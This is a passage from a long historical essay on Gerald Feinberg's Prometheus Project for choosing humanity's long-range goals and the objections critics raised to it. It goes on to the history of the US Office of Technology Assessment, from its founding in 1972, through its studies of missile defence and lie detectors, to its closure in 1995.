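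Milburn compares the whole Project with the Service, a government agency in "Beep", the James Blish story that had set Feinberg thinking about tachyons. The Service receives messages from the future and then makes sure that the events they describe happen. The comparison is apt in one respect, because publicly adopting a goal can help bring it about, just as some of RAND's forecasts might have helped make themselves come true. But Feinberg wanted people to choose among many futures, while the Service enforces only one.

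### Binding people who are not yet born

Any goal that takes many generations to reach involves people who had no part in choosing it. Feinberg asked whether people alive today should, and could, "bind the people of the future to our own purposes". In Milburn's reading, the Project requires a yes to both questions.

One generation probably cannot bind later ones to a goal, because each is free to drop it. Suppose each generation has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a goal it inherits, whatever earlier generations did. The chance that the goal survives ten such handovers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A long-range goal therefore needs to appeal to people whose tastes nobody can predict. Irreversible steps, however, need no cooperation from later generations. If one generation alters the genes its children inherit, those children live with the result whether or not they share the purpose behind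 it.

The best argument on Feinberg's side for binding our descendants is that people do it anyway. The generations that burned coal bound everyone after them to a warmer climate without any purpose in mind. Declining to set goals would not have left later people any freer. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks the present should leave the future alone. It is weaker against someone who would accept limits on irreversible steps but sees no need for humanity to have a common purpose, because people can agree to avoid a disaster without agreeing on a common goal.

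### An agency for the whole species

Feinberg's Prometheus Project was to be a group effort through which humanity chose its goals. He took the name from a Greek word for foresight. Most plans for steering technology begin with a goal and look for somebody to carry it out, but Feinberg began with the people who would choose the goals. In *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021), the physicist Stephen Hsu describes the Project as a global democratic process, which Feinberg outlined in the final chapter of his book.

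In Branscomb's account, a Prometheus Coordinating Agency (PCA) would start the process and involve "perhaps hundreds of millions of people" in setting goals. Feinberg wanted "a sizable portion of the human race" to take part, from all over the world. He knew this would take time, but he thought it urgent and hoped that somebody could call an international convention within two years to begin the work.

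A large government department could have read submissions from 300 million participants, or one in twelve of the roughly 3.6 billion people alive in 1969. If each participant had sent in a single page, and a clerk could read 200 pages a day, 6,000 clerks could have read everything in a working year of 250 days. It is much harder to see how anyone would have turned 300 million pages in hundreds of languages into one set of goals.

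Feinberg did not want to depend on governments, and he considered it at least impractical to depend only on scientists and other intellectuals. Branscomb says little about his reasons. The 1967 letter gives one reason for not leaving the choice to scientists, which is that a choice affecting everybody belongs to everybody, and knowing how to do something gives nobody the right to decide whether others must live with it. The most likely reason for not depending on governments is that each answers to a single nation, while a change in human nature would concern all nations. The failure of the Baruch plan had shown how badly governments could do when the safety of the whole world was at stake. A goal that takes many generations to reach must also outlast every government that agrees to it, so it probably needs support among ordinary people.

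But somebody would still have had to call the convention, pay for it and give the delegates visas. In 1969 that would have meant governments, the United Nations or a group of eminent scientists, which would have brought back the dependence Feinberg hoped to avoid.

The PCA would also have had very little power to change what engineers built. As far as Branscomb's account shows, it would have had no property or authority over anyone, unlike the atomic authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. It would have relied on public agreement, on the theory that once enough people knew what they wanted, their institutions would follow. Branscomb noted that Feinberg gave relatively little attention to how anyone would carry out the policies that followed from the goals.

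### One decision: whether to live indefinitely

Indefinite life is a good test of the process because Feinberg cared about it more than almost anything else and had already identified some of its drawbacks. Neither Branscomb nor Milburn describes him working through a decision from start to finish, so this example is a reconstruction from his premises.

Someone would first propose the goal, as Feinberg and Ettinger in effect already had. Delegates at the convention would then have to agree to put it before the public. Branscomb and Milburn give no rule for choosing those delegates or for keeping a proposal off the list.

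Next, people would need to know what they were deciding about. Feinberg had told Sowers that "it is necessary to know what can be done" before deciding what should be, and that a detailed study of the consequences of freezing would be valuable. A study of indefinite life would soon have had to address births. When every couple has two children and people die at the usual ages, each generation replaces an earlier one and the population holds steady. If nobody died, the same birth rate would make the population grow without limit, and people could stop the growth only by giving up having children almost entirely. People voting for indefinite life would therefore also be deciding whether there should be children. The man in Connecticut had seen this difficulty more clearly than Feinberg had in his first article.

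Participants would then debate the goal, and many would disagree. Feinberg's formula, which would abolish death only for those who do not want to die, would avoid this disagreement only temporarily by letting each person choose separately. People who turned down the treatment would die and people who took it would remain, so within a few generations almost every adult would be someone who had accepted it. Society would then have made a major decision through individual choices.

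The debate would therefore have to end in a common decision, but the accounts of the book do not specify whether a majority would be enough or how to count a country whose government forbade its citizens to take part. A bare majority seems too little for a step that nobody will later want to reverse, but a unanimity rule would let a handful of people keep everyone else mortal.

Even if humanity managed to reach a decision about indefinite life, somebody would have to carry it out. The PCA had no money of its own to pay for the decades of research that a yes vote would require, and after a no vote somebody would have to stop the laboratories that carried on regardless. Feinberg's own forecasting rule was that people will do everything that science allows within 200 years, which makes a no vote look almost pointless, since it could at most delay indefinite life.

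Later generations would probably also want to review the decision. By Feinberg's reasoning, they would have to do so early, while many people still expected to die. Once most voters had lived for two or three centuries, they would judge long life by the values it had given them.

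## How the Prometheus Project was received and what became of it

Feinberg had hoped to see an international convention within two years, but nobody called one, and his coordinating agency was never set up. The book did find readers. Doubleday followed the $4.95 hardcover with a $1.45 paperback, Science and Physics Today both reviewed it, and Frederik Pohl, who edited the science fiction magazine Galaxy, gave his April 1969 editorial the book's title. A physicist and two science fiction writers were not persuaded, and their objections are still worth reading.

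### Branscomb's four objections

Branscomb described the plan as "a kind of global town meeting". He sympathised with Feinberg's purposes and thought him well read in philosophy and religion, but he rejected both premises behind Feinberg's case for beginning in 1969. The first was Feinberg's confidence in the state of scientific knowledge. The second was that people in 1969 could work out an objective ethics for artificial intelligence, genetic manipulation and very long lives, while people who already had these things could not. Branscomb called both premises false without arguing the point, and gave more space to four objections.

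Branscomb expected some readers to give up at page 23, where Feinberg claimed that most immediate problems, including hunger, would soon be solved. He wrote that he kept going only because he was the reviewer. The novelist Philip José Farmer objected to the same claim. According to *WORKS reviews* (2003), a page on a website about Farmer's writing, he discussed the book in Science Fiction Review in August 1970. He explained Feinberg's idea that people should question a technology such as cloning before scientists develop it, but he found it hard to take seriously an author who thought science would solve every current problem within a few years. Feinberg had written "most", not "every", but the claim was still unfortunate in a book that asked readers to trust its author's predictions. It does not affect the argument for thinking ahead about irreversible changes, which someone can accept while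 expecting hunger to last.

Branscomb was sarcastic about the politics, suggesting that Feinberg look at how well Moral Re-Armament had done in the Soviet Union and China. That movement, Christian in origin, hoped to remake the world by persuading individuals to live by strict moral standards, and it had failed under communist governments. A worldwide debate about goals would have faced the same censorship. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China together held more than a quarter of the world's people. "A sizable portion of the human race" might have taken part without them, but the result could hardly have represented humanity as a whole.

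Branscomb thought that carrying out goals was a bigger problem than setting them. He argued that Americans raised in the Judeo-Christian tradition would all vote to end ignorance and poverty, and that the country had the wealth and knowledge to do it. Nixon's income floor, proposed three months earlier, later failed in the Senate, although hardly anyone there opposed the goal of ending poverty. But this example supports Branscomb's point only for goals that everybody already shares. Feinberg was worried about goals on which people differ, such as whether to abolish death, and choosing those goals is a large part of the problem.

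Branscomb's last objection was that Feinberg had left a conflict in his own thinking unresolved. On his final page, Feinberg called the search for goals an expression of his "ultimate belief" in human rationality, but on page 50 he had based his case for transforming humanity on the mind's despair at its own limits. The two statements are logically compatible, since a rational person might be unhappy about dying. Together, though, they make a poor basis for a plan, because Feinberg would be asking people he considers desperate to decide on the most drastic step they could ever take. Branscomb also agreed "not one bit" with Feinberg about the transformation itself.

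Branscomb, who headed the National Bureau of Standards, is the only government official known to have responded to the book. There is no sign that any legislator did, although some senators were interested in the subject. In January 1969, Muskie and fifteen other senators had proposed a select committee to study how science and technology would affect people's thinking, health, work and individuality over the next fifty years (*Senate Resolution 78*, Muskie, 1969). Congress knew how to set up such a committee, but Feinberg did not want to depend on governments and had not proposed anything for it to vote on.

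### Russ on conditioning the young

In February 1969, a Time profile quoted by Milburn reported that Feinberg found the monthly Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction as compelling as any learned journal. Seven months later, that magazine published the harshest review of his book, in which the novelist and critic Joanna Russ (1969) called the book "stupid beyond description, shallow beyond bearing". She thought Feinberg had added only naivety to ideas about immortality, artificial intelligence and extended consciousness that science fiction had been exploring for years. She also thought nobody was equal to the question he raised, but that some people at least had doubts.

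Her main exhibit was a passage on page 166 about getting later generations to share the chosen goals. Feinberg's reasoning there runs as follows.

1. Every society conditions its children into certain beliefs and ways of behaving.
2. It mostly does this without noticing.
3. Doing it consciously would involve no new moral principle.
4. The only question is therefore which principles to instil, and the freely chosen goals of the human race are worthy candidates.

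Russ said that by trying to keep morality out of the discussion, Feinberg had fallen into "the oldest and most vicious of ethical fallacies".

The argument fails at its third step, because whether conditioning is conscious matters less than whether people can escape it. Parents and schools already teach values, often deliberately, and few people object. But a child's parents, friends, teachers and priest ordinarily disagree with one another, and by comparing them the child can come to reject some of what each one says. A programme to instil a single set of goals in everybody would have to suppress the competing views, or it would not work much better than ordinary upbringing.

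Feinberg had a reason to want such conditioning. If it raised each generation's chance of keeping an inherited goal from 90 to 99 per cent, the goal's chance of surviving ten handovers would rise from about 35 to about 90 per cent. Conditioning would therefore address the weakest point in the idea of long-range goals. But it would do so by taking away later people's ability to drop the goals, so only the generation that held the convention would have "freely chosen" them. Russ had identified the most direct conflict between the Project's two aims of letting humanity choose and making the choice last.

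### What keeping options open is worth

In place of Feinberg's many possible goals, Branscomb proposed the single goal of keeping humanity's options open and preserving variety in the gene pool. For the short term he recommended humility, to keep the vultures off man's liver, a reference to Prometheus's punishment for stealing fire. This advice seems sensible, and a small calculation helps to show when it is.

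Suppose that an irreversible change, such as a genetic alteration that all later children will inherit, is equally likely to turn out to be worth +10 or −10. Making the change now is worth 0 on average. Waiting costs 1 and reveals which value is the true one, so that people can accept a good change and refuse a bad one. If nobody interferes, waiting is worth half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. But let *q* be the probability that someone else forces the change on everybody before the answer is known. A forced change is worth 0 on average, and people have still paid for waiting. The value of waiting is therefore

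5(1 − *q*) − 1 = 4 − 5*q*.

Waiting beats acting now only if *q* is below 0.8.

This gives Branscomb's case a good deal of support. Even if there is a 50% chance that somebody else will act first, waiting is worth 1.5 and acting now is worth nothing. His case gets stronger if the bad outcome is much worse than the good one is good. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, acting now is worth −45 and waiting is worth 4 − 50*q*, so waiting is better unless *q* is above 0.98.

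Waiting keeps options open only if nobody goes ahead in the meantime, and Branscomb did not say who would stop a government or a company that wanted to. If Feinberg's 200-year forecasting rule is right, *q* gets close to 1 over a long enough period, and people wait for an answer that arrives too late. An agreement that cut *q* from 0.6 to 0.2 would raise the value of waiting from 1 to 3, and with a −100 outcome at stake the agreement would be worth ten times as much. Getting it would take the kind of worldwide discussion that Branscomb had just mocked, although people would only have to agree to hold off.

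People must also learn something by waiting. Let *a* be the probability that the eventual verdict is correct. The value of waiting is 5(2*a* − 1)(1 − *q*) − 1. If *a* is 0.8, waiting is worthwhile only when *q* is below about 0.67. If *a* is 0.6, it is never worthwhile, even when nobody interferes. Trials can make *a* fairly high for a new drug, but for something as unfamiliar as a shared consciousness, *a* might stay close to 0.5 however long people waited.

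The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as +10. Feinberg would have scored the remaking of human nature as a gain and Branscomb as a disaster, and they might have disagreed even if they had known all the facts. The Prometheus Project was meant to settle that kind of disagreement, and a policy of waiting can only postpone it.

### Task forces and an atlas of goals

Other people in those years also thought that humanity was drifting, and proposed more modest responses. The biophysicist John Platt published an essay, *What We Must Do*, in *Science* in the same month as Branscomb's review. Platt took for granted that the goal was to survive the next few decades. He thought people lacked organised effort of the kind that scientists had made in the Second World War. He recalled how the British physicist Patrick Blackett gathered a few ingenious people to work on hunting submarines,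 and how their analysis improved results roughly tenfold within months.

Platt wanted discussion groups in every laboratory, then study teams, and before long new centres on the scale of Los Alamos or RAND, where people from different fields would work full-time on the world's crises. None of this work would need to be secret, as the bomb project had been. He proposed task forces in six areas to start with. One would design peace-keeping mechanisms, including some that no government would yet accept, so that a plan would be ready when a crisis made leaders willing to try it. Another would work on food and simpler contraceptives. Others would apply game theory to conflicts in which both sides can lose, put psychology and economics to practical use, devise new measures of social well-being, and study why some social inventions succeed. Under economics he asked whether full employment could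 be separated from inflation, a question Leontief had found unanswered in the automation commission's plan.

Platt knew that many scientists thought society changed too slowly for any of this to help. In reply, he cited a study he had done with the political scientist Karl Deutsch of about forty major achievements in social science, such as opinion polling and Keynesian economics. He reported that over half of the major social innovations since 1940 had been adopted or had wide effects within twelve years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study covered only successes and left out failures such as the Baruch plan. It shows how quickly successful ideas spread, but not how many ideas fail. One of Platt's examples was PPB, a budgeting method in which agencies compare programmes by what they achieve for the money. He wrote that it was sweeping through every large organisation,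 but the Nixon administration stopped requiring it of civilian agencies in 1971, though the Pentagon kept a version.

He was more persuasive on how to get people to cooperate. He argued that a future benefit motivates nobody until an inventive person turns part of it into a present advantage for everyone whose help is needed. In his example of toll roads, no legislature would pay for the highways drivers needed, so someone devised a public corporation that could borrow against future tolls. This gave builders work and bondholders a return straight away. Feinberg had no similar way to offer people an immediate benefit. Someone asked in 1969 to help plan for a shared consciousness some centuries away would have gained only an interesting discussion.

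The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, industrialists and officials founded in 1968, came closer to Feinberg's subject. It was famous for computer models of economic growth and its limits, but in *Goals for Mankind*, Laszlo (1977) turned from resources to what people wanted. The first part of this 460-page report is a "world atlas" of the current goals of countries, regions, the United Nations, multinational corporations, the World Council of Churches and the Roman Catholic Church. The second part proposes global goals for security, food, energy and development, and includes a chapter on the gap between these and the goals people actually had. The third part draws on religions and modern world views for a sense of solidarity that might close the gap.

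The atlas came first because Laszlo held that a society's religion and culture help to predict how it will respond to a new policy, so planners should learn about them before proposing new goals. Feinberg had left out this step, which is relevant to Branscomb's worry about implementation. But surveying goals does not settle which ones to choose. Compiling the atlas also meant deciding whose wishes to record as a region's own. The chapter divisions show how much this matters, since Australia, with about 14 million people, has its own chapter, while all of Africa shares one with the Middle East. Feinberg wanted people to discuss their goals themselves, and expected them to change their minds as they did.

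### Feinberg's later work

Feinberg summarised the Project in four pages of the *Journal of Social Philosophy* in 1971 and returned to it in a second book, *Consequences of Growth: The Prospects for a Limitless Future* (1977). The subtitle reads like a reply to the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In the new book, which Milburn quotes, Feinberg complains of the "temporal provincialism inherent in most human thought" and maintains that people now have more power to determine the future than to predict it.

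Eight years later, Feinberg made predictions anyway in *Solid Clues* (1985), a forecast of the next few decades of science. He predicted computers that would be partners in human thought, perhaps wired directly to the brain, replacement organs grown from a patient's own cells, and cures for genetic diseases "in the very near future". A scientist reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books went through these claims one by one. He pointed out that nobody could read thoughts from outside the skull, because the radio waves from nerve impulses would be hundreds of kilometres long and could not reveal which nerve cell had sent them. A direct link would need thousands or even millions of electrodes in the brain, and he doubted that many scientists would volunteer for that. He also wrote that the only way to repair a gene in mice was to inject thousands of copies of a healthy one and hope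 that one landed in a useful place.

The reviewer was right about the near future. Regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease and thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders, only in 2023, thirty-eight years after the book. But Feinberg was right about the direction. Paralysed volunteers have since moved a cursor by thought, using implants with about a thousand electrodes, and many scientists now work with AI systems in much the way he described. He usually expected technologies sooner than they came. This matters for someone who wants humanity to choose before a technology arrives, because people who are warned decades ahead lose interest long before they need the warning.

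The reviewer also noticed, as Feinberg had not, that doctors could already test an embryo for thalassaemia at eight or nine weeks, and that parents who carried the gene could then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. By the end of 1983 the number of affected babies born each year had fallen from 70 to 2 in Cyprus and from 300 to 150 in Greece. Individual couples at their local clinics had changed human heredity without any convention to approve it. Many people would call this a success, but it was also, on a small scale, what Feinberg feared, since nobody had asked where a long series of such decisions might lead.

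While working on *Solid Clues*, Feinberg came across a paper by Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines from individual molecules. Drexler later invited him to join the advisory board of the Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote this technology and prepare society for it. In an interview for the institute's newsletter (Shafer 1990, *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions*), Feinberg worried that it might already be too late for some technologies. He wanted the broadest possible public debate, involving organised religion and any other group that felt it had a stake.

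When asked whether government should play a role, Feinberg said the question assumed that people already knew what they wanted as a species. He thought government might eventually help carry out a policy but should not do the larger planning. He had held much the same view in 1969, and it still left open how a debate would lead to a decision.

Feinberg's comments to Shafer about his own conduct were new. He said that if he discovered how to control ageing, he would be inclined not to publish until there was some consensus about what to do with it, because once people knew the method, somebody would use it. In 1967 he had called leaving such decisions to the inventor the worst form of technocracy, yet an inventor who withholds a discovery is also deciding for everyone, including the people who will die in the meantime. Feinberg seems to have recognised this difficulty, since he described the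 view as purely personal, did not urge it on others, and hoped for a framework that would spare individual scientists the choice.

Secrecy would probably not have given him much time. Suppose nine other laboratories are working on ageing and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same method within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. Using that figure as *q* in the earlier example makes waiting worth about 0.9, which is better than nothing but far below 4. The same thing happened with Feinberg's best-known idea, tachyons, which three other physicists had proposed under another name in 1962, five years before he did.

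### Who took up the idea

The clearest case of influence is in literary theory. Milburn reports that the critic Ihab Hassan drew on Feinberg in two essays, from 1973 and 1977, that helped introduce posthumanism. This is the view that five centuries of humanism might be ending as people changed what a human being is. Hassan cited the Prometheus Project as one of several signs of a growing urge to go beyond human limits. He was interested in Feinberg's ambition for humanity, and the system for letting humanity vote on it mattered little to his argument.

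The project's link to the Foresight Institute is less clear. Feinberg advised the institute, and his views suited it well. But the institute had proposed its own discussion groups from the start, before he joined, and Drexler's writing was what drew him in. The institute's later safety guidelines for nanotechnology reflect Drexler's concerns more than the project's idea of a worldwide choice of goals.

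Recent proposals to ask humanity what it wants from AI look even more like the Project, but there is no good evidence that they descend from it. Stephen Hsu knew Feinberg's physics but had only recently come across the book when he wrote about it in 2021. His *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* calls it one of the first serious treatments of AI and genetic engineering outside fiction. The book's entry in PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, carries a blurb about hiding the Earth from aliens, which evidently belongs to a novel of the same name. People who worry about irreversible technology can easily arrive at Feinberg's question without having read him. Hsu had a similar experience in physics, when he and a colleague worked out the force that arises when two particles exchange a pair of neutrinos and learned afterwards that Feinberg had studied it first.

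## Technology assessment and the US Office of Technology Assessment

Feinberg wanted the whole species to choose its goals and hoped to do so without depending on governments. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat in the US House of Representatives, had the much more modest aim of letting Congress know what a technology might do before voting on it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for that purpose in 1972. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, including indirect ones, to inform public decisions. OTA lasted until 1995 and never had authority over anyone, so its record is a good test of whether advice alone can steer technology.

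### From "early warning" to a bill

In October 1966 the House subcommittee on science, research and development, chaired by Daddario, published the first report to use the term "technology assessment", according to Hahn and Chalk's *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (1972). The subcommittee listed unplanned harms, including toxic pesticides, radioactive waste and snooping through computer data banks, and called for an "early warning" system covering good effects as well as bad. On 7 March 1967 Daddario introduced a bill to create a Technology Assessment Board, mainly to start a discussion. He thought assessment could stifle useful inventions, but also that technologists often failed to see the risks of their own work and that many effects were irreversible.

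The subcommittee then asked for several studies. Researchers at the Library of Congress reviewed 14 cases in which Congress had needed technical information. The National Academy of Engineering ran three trial assessments, on noise from subsonic aircraft, teaching aids such as computers and television, and multiphasic health screening, which gives each patient a battery of tests in one visit. The noise study looked for remedies to a known problem, while the other two started with a technology and tried to trace its effects, which is harder because the list of possible effects is open-ended. The engineers concluded that a task force of experts with varied backgrounds could overcome its members' biases, but this is weak evidence because they were judging their own trials.

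Some witnesses thought the whole idea was a mistake. Critics in industry spoke of "technology arrestment", as Kunkle (1995) recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to trace the effects of technology, and that government should simply make polluters pay a fee. But a fee works well only once somebody has found out that something does harm and roughly how much. In 1967 another economist, Ronald Ridker, had observed that nobody had yet ventured to say how large a charge on air pollution should be.

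Daddario replied that he did not intend to regulate anything. He increasingly presented his plan as a source of information for Congress. Congress had complained for years that it had to judge enormous technical programmes by relying on the claims of the executive agencies that wanted to run them. This argument persuaded colleagues who had little interest in pesticides.

### Who should have to prove what

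A National Academy of Sciences panel worked out the principles of technology assessment in the National Research Council's *Technology* (1969). The panel asked who should bear the burden of proof when nobody knows whether a technology is harmful. Objectors customarily bore it, so companies released chemicals until somebody could show damage, and by then producers and customers had a stake in continuing. The panel thought this too risky, but it also opposed making every manufacturer prove to an agency that each new product was harmless. It argued that good inventions would go unused and that no agency had an objective measure of a product's net value to society.

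A short calculation shows why one rule will not suit every technology. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is not. Allowing it is better than banning it when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the possible harm and benefit are equally large, people should allow the technology unless it is more likely than not to be harmful. If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, even a 2 per cent chance of harm is too high. Congress already required the makers of drugs and nuclear reactors to prove their case beforehand. The panel wanted politicians to decide openly where else to apply that rule. It would have objected to the formula because the benefit (*B*) and the harm (*H*) usually fall on different people, and it saw no agreed way to subtract one person's loss from another's gain.

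The panel did offer one general principle, which was to count irreversibility as a disadvantage. A polluted lake is harder to restore than a polluted river, for example, so a town should be more reluctant to put its waste into the lake. Branscomb's advice to keep options open was similar, but the panel applied its principle to everyday decisions about dams and sewage.

The National Research Council panel was fairly optimistic about the problem of timing that Collingridge later made famous. It thought assessment could still work when a product was about to go on sale, if large interests had not yet formed around it. Intervening much earlier might rule out benefits nobody had thought of. The panel suggested imagining a technology at 10, 1,000 and a million times its current scale to help foresee its effects. Americans had about 100,000 television sets in 1948 and 50 million roughly a decade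 later, so a forecaster who assumed steady growth would have missed most of the important effects.

In the chapter *Approaches and Recommendations* (National Academies Press), the panel proposed a new body that would study and recommend but have no power to sponsor or forbid anything. The panel feared that an agency able to block inventions would face political pressure it could not resist. It also thought that politicians should choose between people's conflicting interests. To give the advice influence, it proposed one office close to the President and another close to Congress, both of which would recommend specific actions. Congress later created only its own office, whose practice was not to make recommendations.

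The panel also saw how good advice could backfire. For example, assessors might compare two ways of bringing television into schools, central broadcasts and tapes that teachers can play when they like, and find that tapes would give teachers more independence. School officials who distrust teachers would then know which technology to oppose. If they were better organised than the teachers, the assessment would help defeat the option teachers preferred.

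### Experts or the public

The two academies disagreed about who should take part in assessments. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the debate from 1967 to 1972, the scientists wanted broad participation from the early stages, with "surrogate representatives" for people too scattered or weak to organise. The engineers wanted experts to do the work and ask affected groups for their views.

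Harold Green, a law professor, thought experts should not assess technologies at all. He wanted scientists to explain the benefits and risks in ordinary language so the public could decide through its elected representatives. Harvey Brooks, Harvard's dean of engineering, accepted public hearings on the evidence but thought complete openness at every stage would destroy the integrity of the process. Emmanuel Mesthene, also of Harvard, expected technocracy if experts ran everything and chaos if everyone took part, and he admitted that nobody had found a third way. Anthony Wedgwood Benn, Britain's Minister of Technology, compared the claim that ordinary people knew too little with the old arguments against votes for women. He thought people's suspicion that nobody cared about their opinions would be a harder obstacle.

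Daddario's 1967 bill gave members of the public all five seats on the governing board. Later drafts gave them seven of 13 seats, then six of 14, then four of 11. In February 1972 Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, told the House that under the latest draft the President would appoint or influence a majority of the board. He proposed filling it with members of Congress instead. The House agreed by 29 votes to 19 and passed the amended bill by 256 to 118. The public lost its seats because of a struggle between Congress and the President, not because anyone had shown that public members would do the job badly. After witnesses at Senate hearings asked for some public role, Congress added an advisory council. President Nixon signed the Act on 13 October.

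The advisory council had little influence. Kunkle describes how the board approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the council's next meeting. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 because the council had been pushed aside.

### How OTA produced a report

The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the director as a nonvoting member. The board or the director could start a study, but most requests came from congressional committees. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* and *The Assessment Process* describe the usual steps in a study.

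1. OTA staff discussed a committee's needs with its members and aides.
2. The committee's chairman sent a formal request.
3. Staff checked that OTA could do the work and that interest in it was broad and bipartisan, and the director sent the board a proposal.
4. The board decided whether to go ahead.
5. OTA chose an advisory panel for the study, gathered data, hired contractors and held workshops.
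6. OTA staff and outside experts reviewed the draft.
7. The director approved the report and sent it to the board before release.

Nearly 5,000 outsiders took part in OTA's panels and workshops each year. They did not have to agree with one another, because OTA alone was responsible for what it published. A typical report described several options for Congress and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. This protected OTA, since members of Congress who disliked a recommendation could have cut its budget. Deciding which options and effects to include still required value judgments, and the scholar Richard Sclove later complained that OTA's work hid them behind an appearance of objectivity.

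Congress gave OTA $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked in 1992. From 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and OTA relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers, and workshop proceedings.

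OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects to study and lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the office from 1979 to 1993, surveyed committees about what they wanted and won their trust. But this approach meant OTA did less early warning, because committees mostly ask about matters already before them, and by then a technology usually has money and supporters.

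### One assessment: the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In April 1984 OTA published a background paper on it by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged a near-perfect defence too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, according to a critical report that year by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Gibbons sent the paper to three outside analysts, who praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, which would be a reasonable objection to any set of referees. The administration also charged that OTA had revealed defence secrets, but this proved unfounded.

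In 1985 Congress used a spending law to request a larger study of whether SDI was feasible, whether it would survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology, and whether anyone could write the software. OTA spent two years on the study and published *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) in May 1988. OTA concluded that Soviet missiles might knock out an early version of the system, as the Los Angeles Times reported in June. It also warned that the software might fail the first and only time anyone used it. Programmers normally find and fix faults by running a program under real conditions, but nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test.

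The effect of OTA's work on SDI is hard to identify. Congress had given SDI less than Reagan asked for every year since the programme began, so OTA's 1988 report did not start the cuts. Around 1990 the Pentagon replaced its planned large satellites, each carrying several interceptors, with many small ones that would be harder to destroy. This addressed one of OTA's criticisms, but others had made it too. The government ended SDI in 1993 without deploying any of the shield. At most, OTA probably gave sceptics in Congress better arguments.

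The political damage to OTA is clearer. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that most of its reports were useless and that its work on SDI was "both pernicious and distorted".

### Does advice count as steering?

OTA's advice could change what people built only through someone who controlled money or law. It had the best chance with programmes like SDI, because Congress funded them and a majority, if persuaded, could cut them the following year. It had much less influence over products that companies paid for themselves.

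OTA's refusal to make recommendations also makes its influence hard to measure. An auditor who recommends a change can check later whether the agency made it. OTA gave Congress several options, and Congress was likely to choose something like one of them anyway, so a later law that matches an option is weak evidence that OTA influenced it.

The Congressional Research Service says only in general terms that OTA's assessments helped to shape laws on energy, health care and other subjects. OTA's work on lie detectors is one of the better specific examples. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to test more federal employees, partly to catch people who leaked secrets. The House Government Operations Committee, chaired by Jack Brooks, who had remade OTA's board, asked OTA to review the science. OTA reported within the year that there was very little evidence that the tests worked for screening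 employees. When few people are guilty, even a fairly accurate test accuses many innocent people. If five of 1,000 employees have leaked secrets and the test is right 90 per cent of the time, it will catch four or five of them and wrongly accuse about 100 others.

In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, and the committees behind the law cited OTA's findings. The findings probably helped, but unions had campaigned for such a ban for years, and many states already had one. Congress also exempted the government's own tests, the main subject of OTA's review.

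Even a small influence could have justified OTA's cost. In the late 1980s, Congress was spending nearly $4 billion a year on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). If OTA's advice had improved the use of that money by 1 per cent, the gain would have been nearly $40 million a year, about twice OTA's annual budget. This calculation is not evidence that OTA's advice had such an effect.

### Why Congress closed it

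Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and they looked for savings in Congress's own budget. OTA was an easy target, although it cost only about $14 of every $1 million of federal spending in 1995.

Their main argument was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, praised OTA's staff but said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the General Accounting Office (GAO) could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the GAO employed auditors and that the CRS was busy answering members' requests. Packard also suggested the National Academy of Sciences as an alternative. The engineer Jon Peha later objected that the academies usually tell Congress what to do, while many members want a fair account of their options.

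The complaint about speed was stronger. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders pointed to its briefings and testimony, which were quicker. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, which supports their quality but does not answer Walker's complaint about timing.

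Accusations of bias went back to OTA's early years. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining about Senator Edward Kennedy, and a 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of serving Kennedy's interests. But Heritage, despite its anger over SDI, praised OTA's independence and found its quality controls as careful as the GAO's. A likelier source of bias was the choice of questions. Committee chairmen came from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until January 1995, OTA's last year. The chairmen's concerns would have shaped much of OTA's work even if it had answered every question neutrally.

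Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have moved OTA's work to the CRS, cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs, and reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million. According to a Senate committee, the House adopted a transfer of this kind. The committee rejected the transfer because it thought the merger would harm the CRS. The final law paid only for closing OTA, which shut that autumn.

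### The American successor

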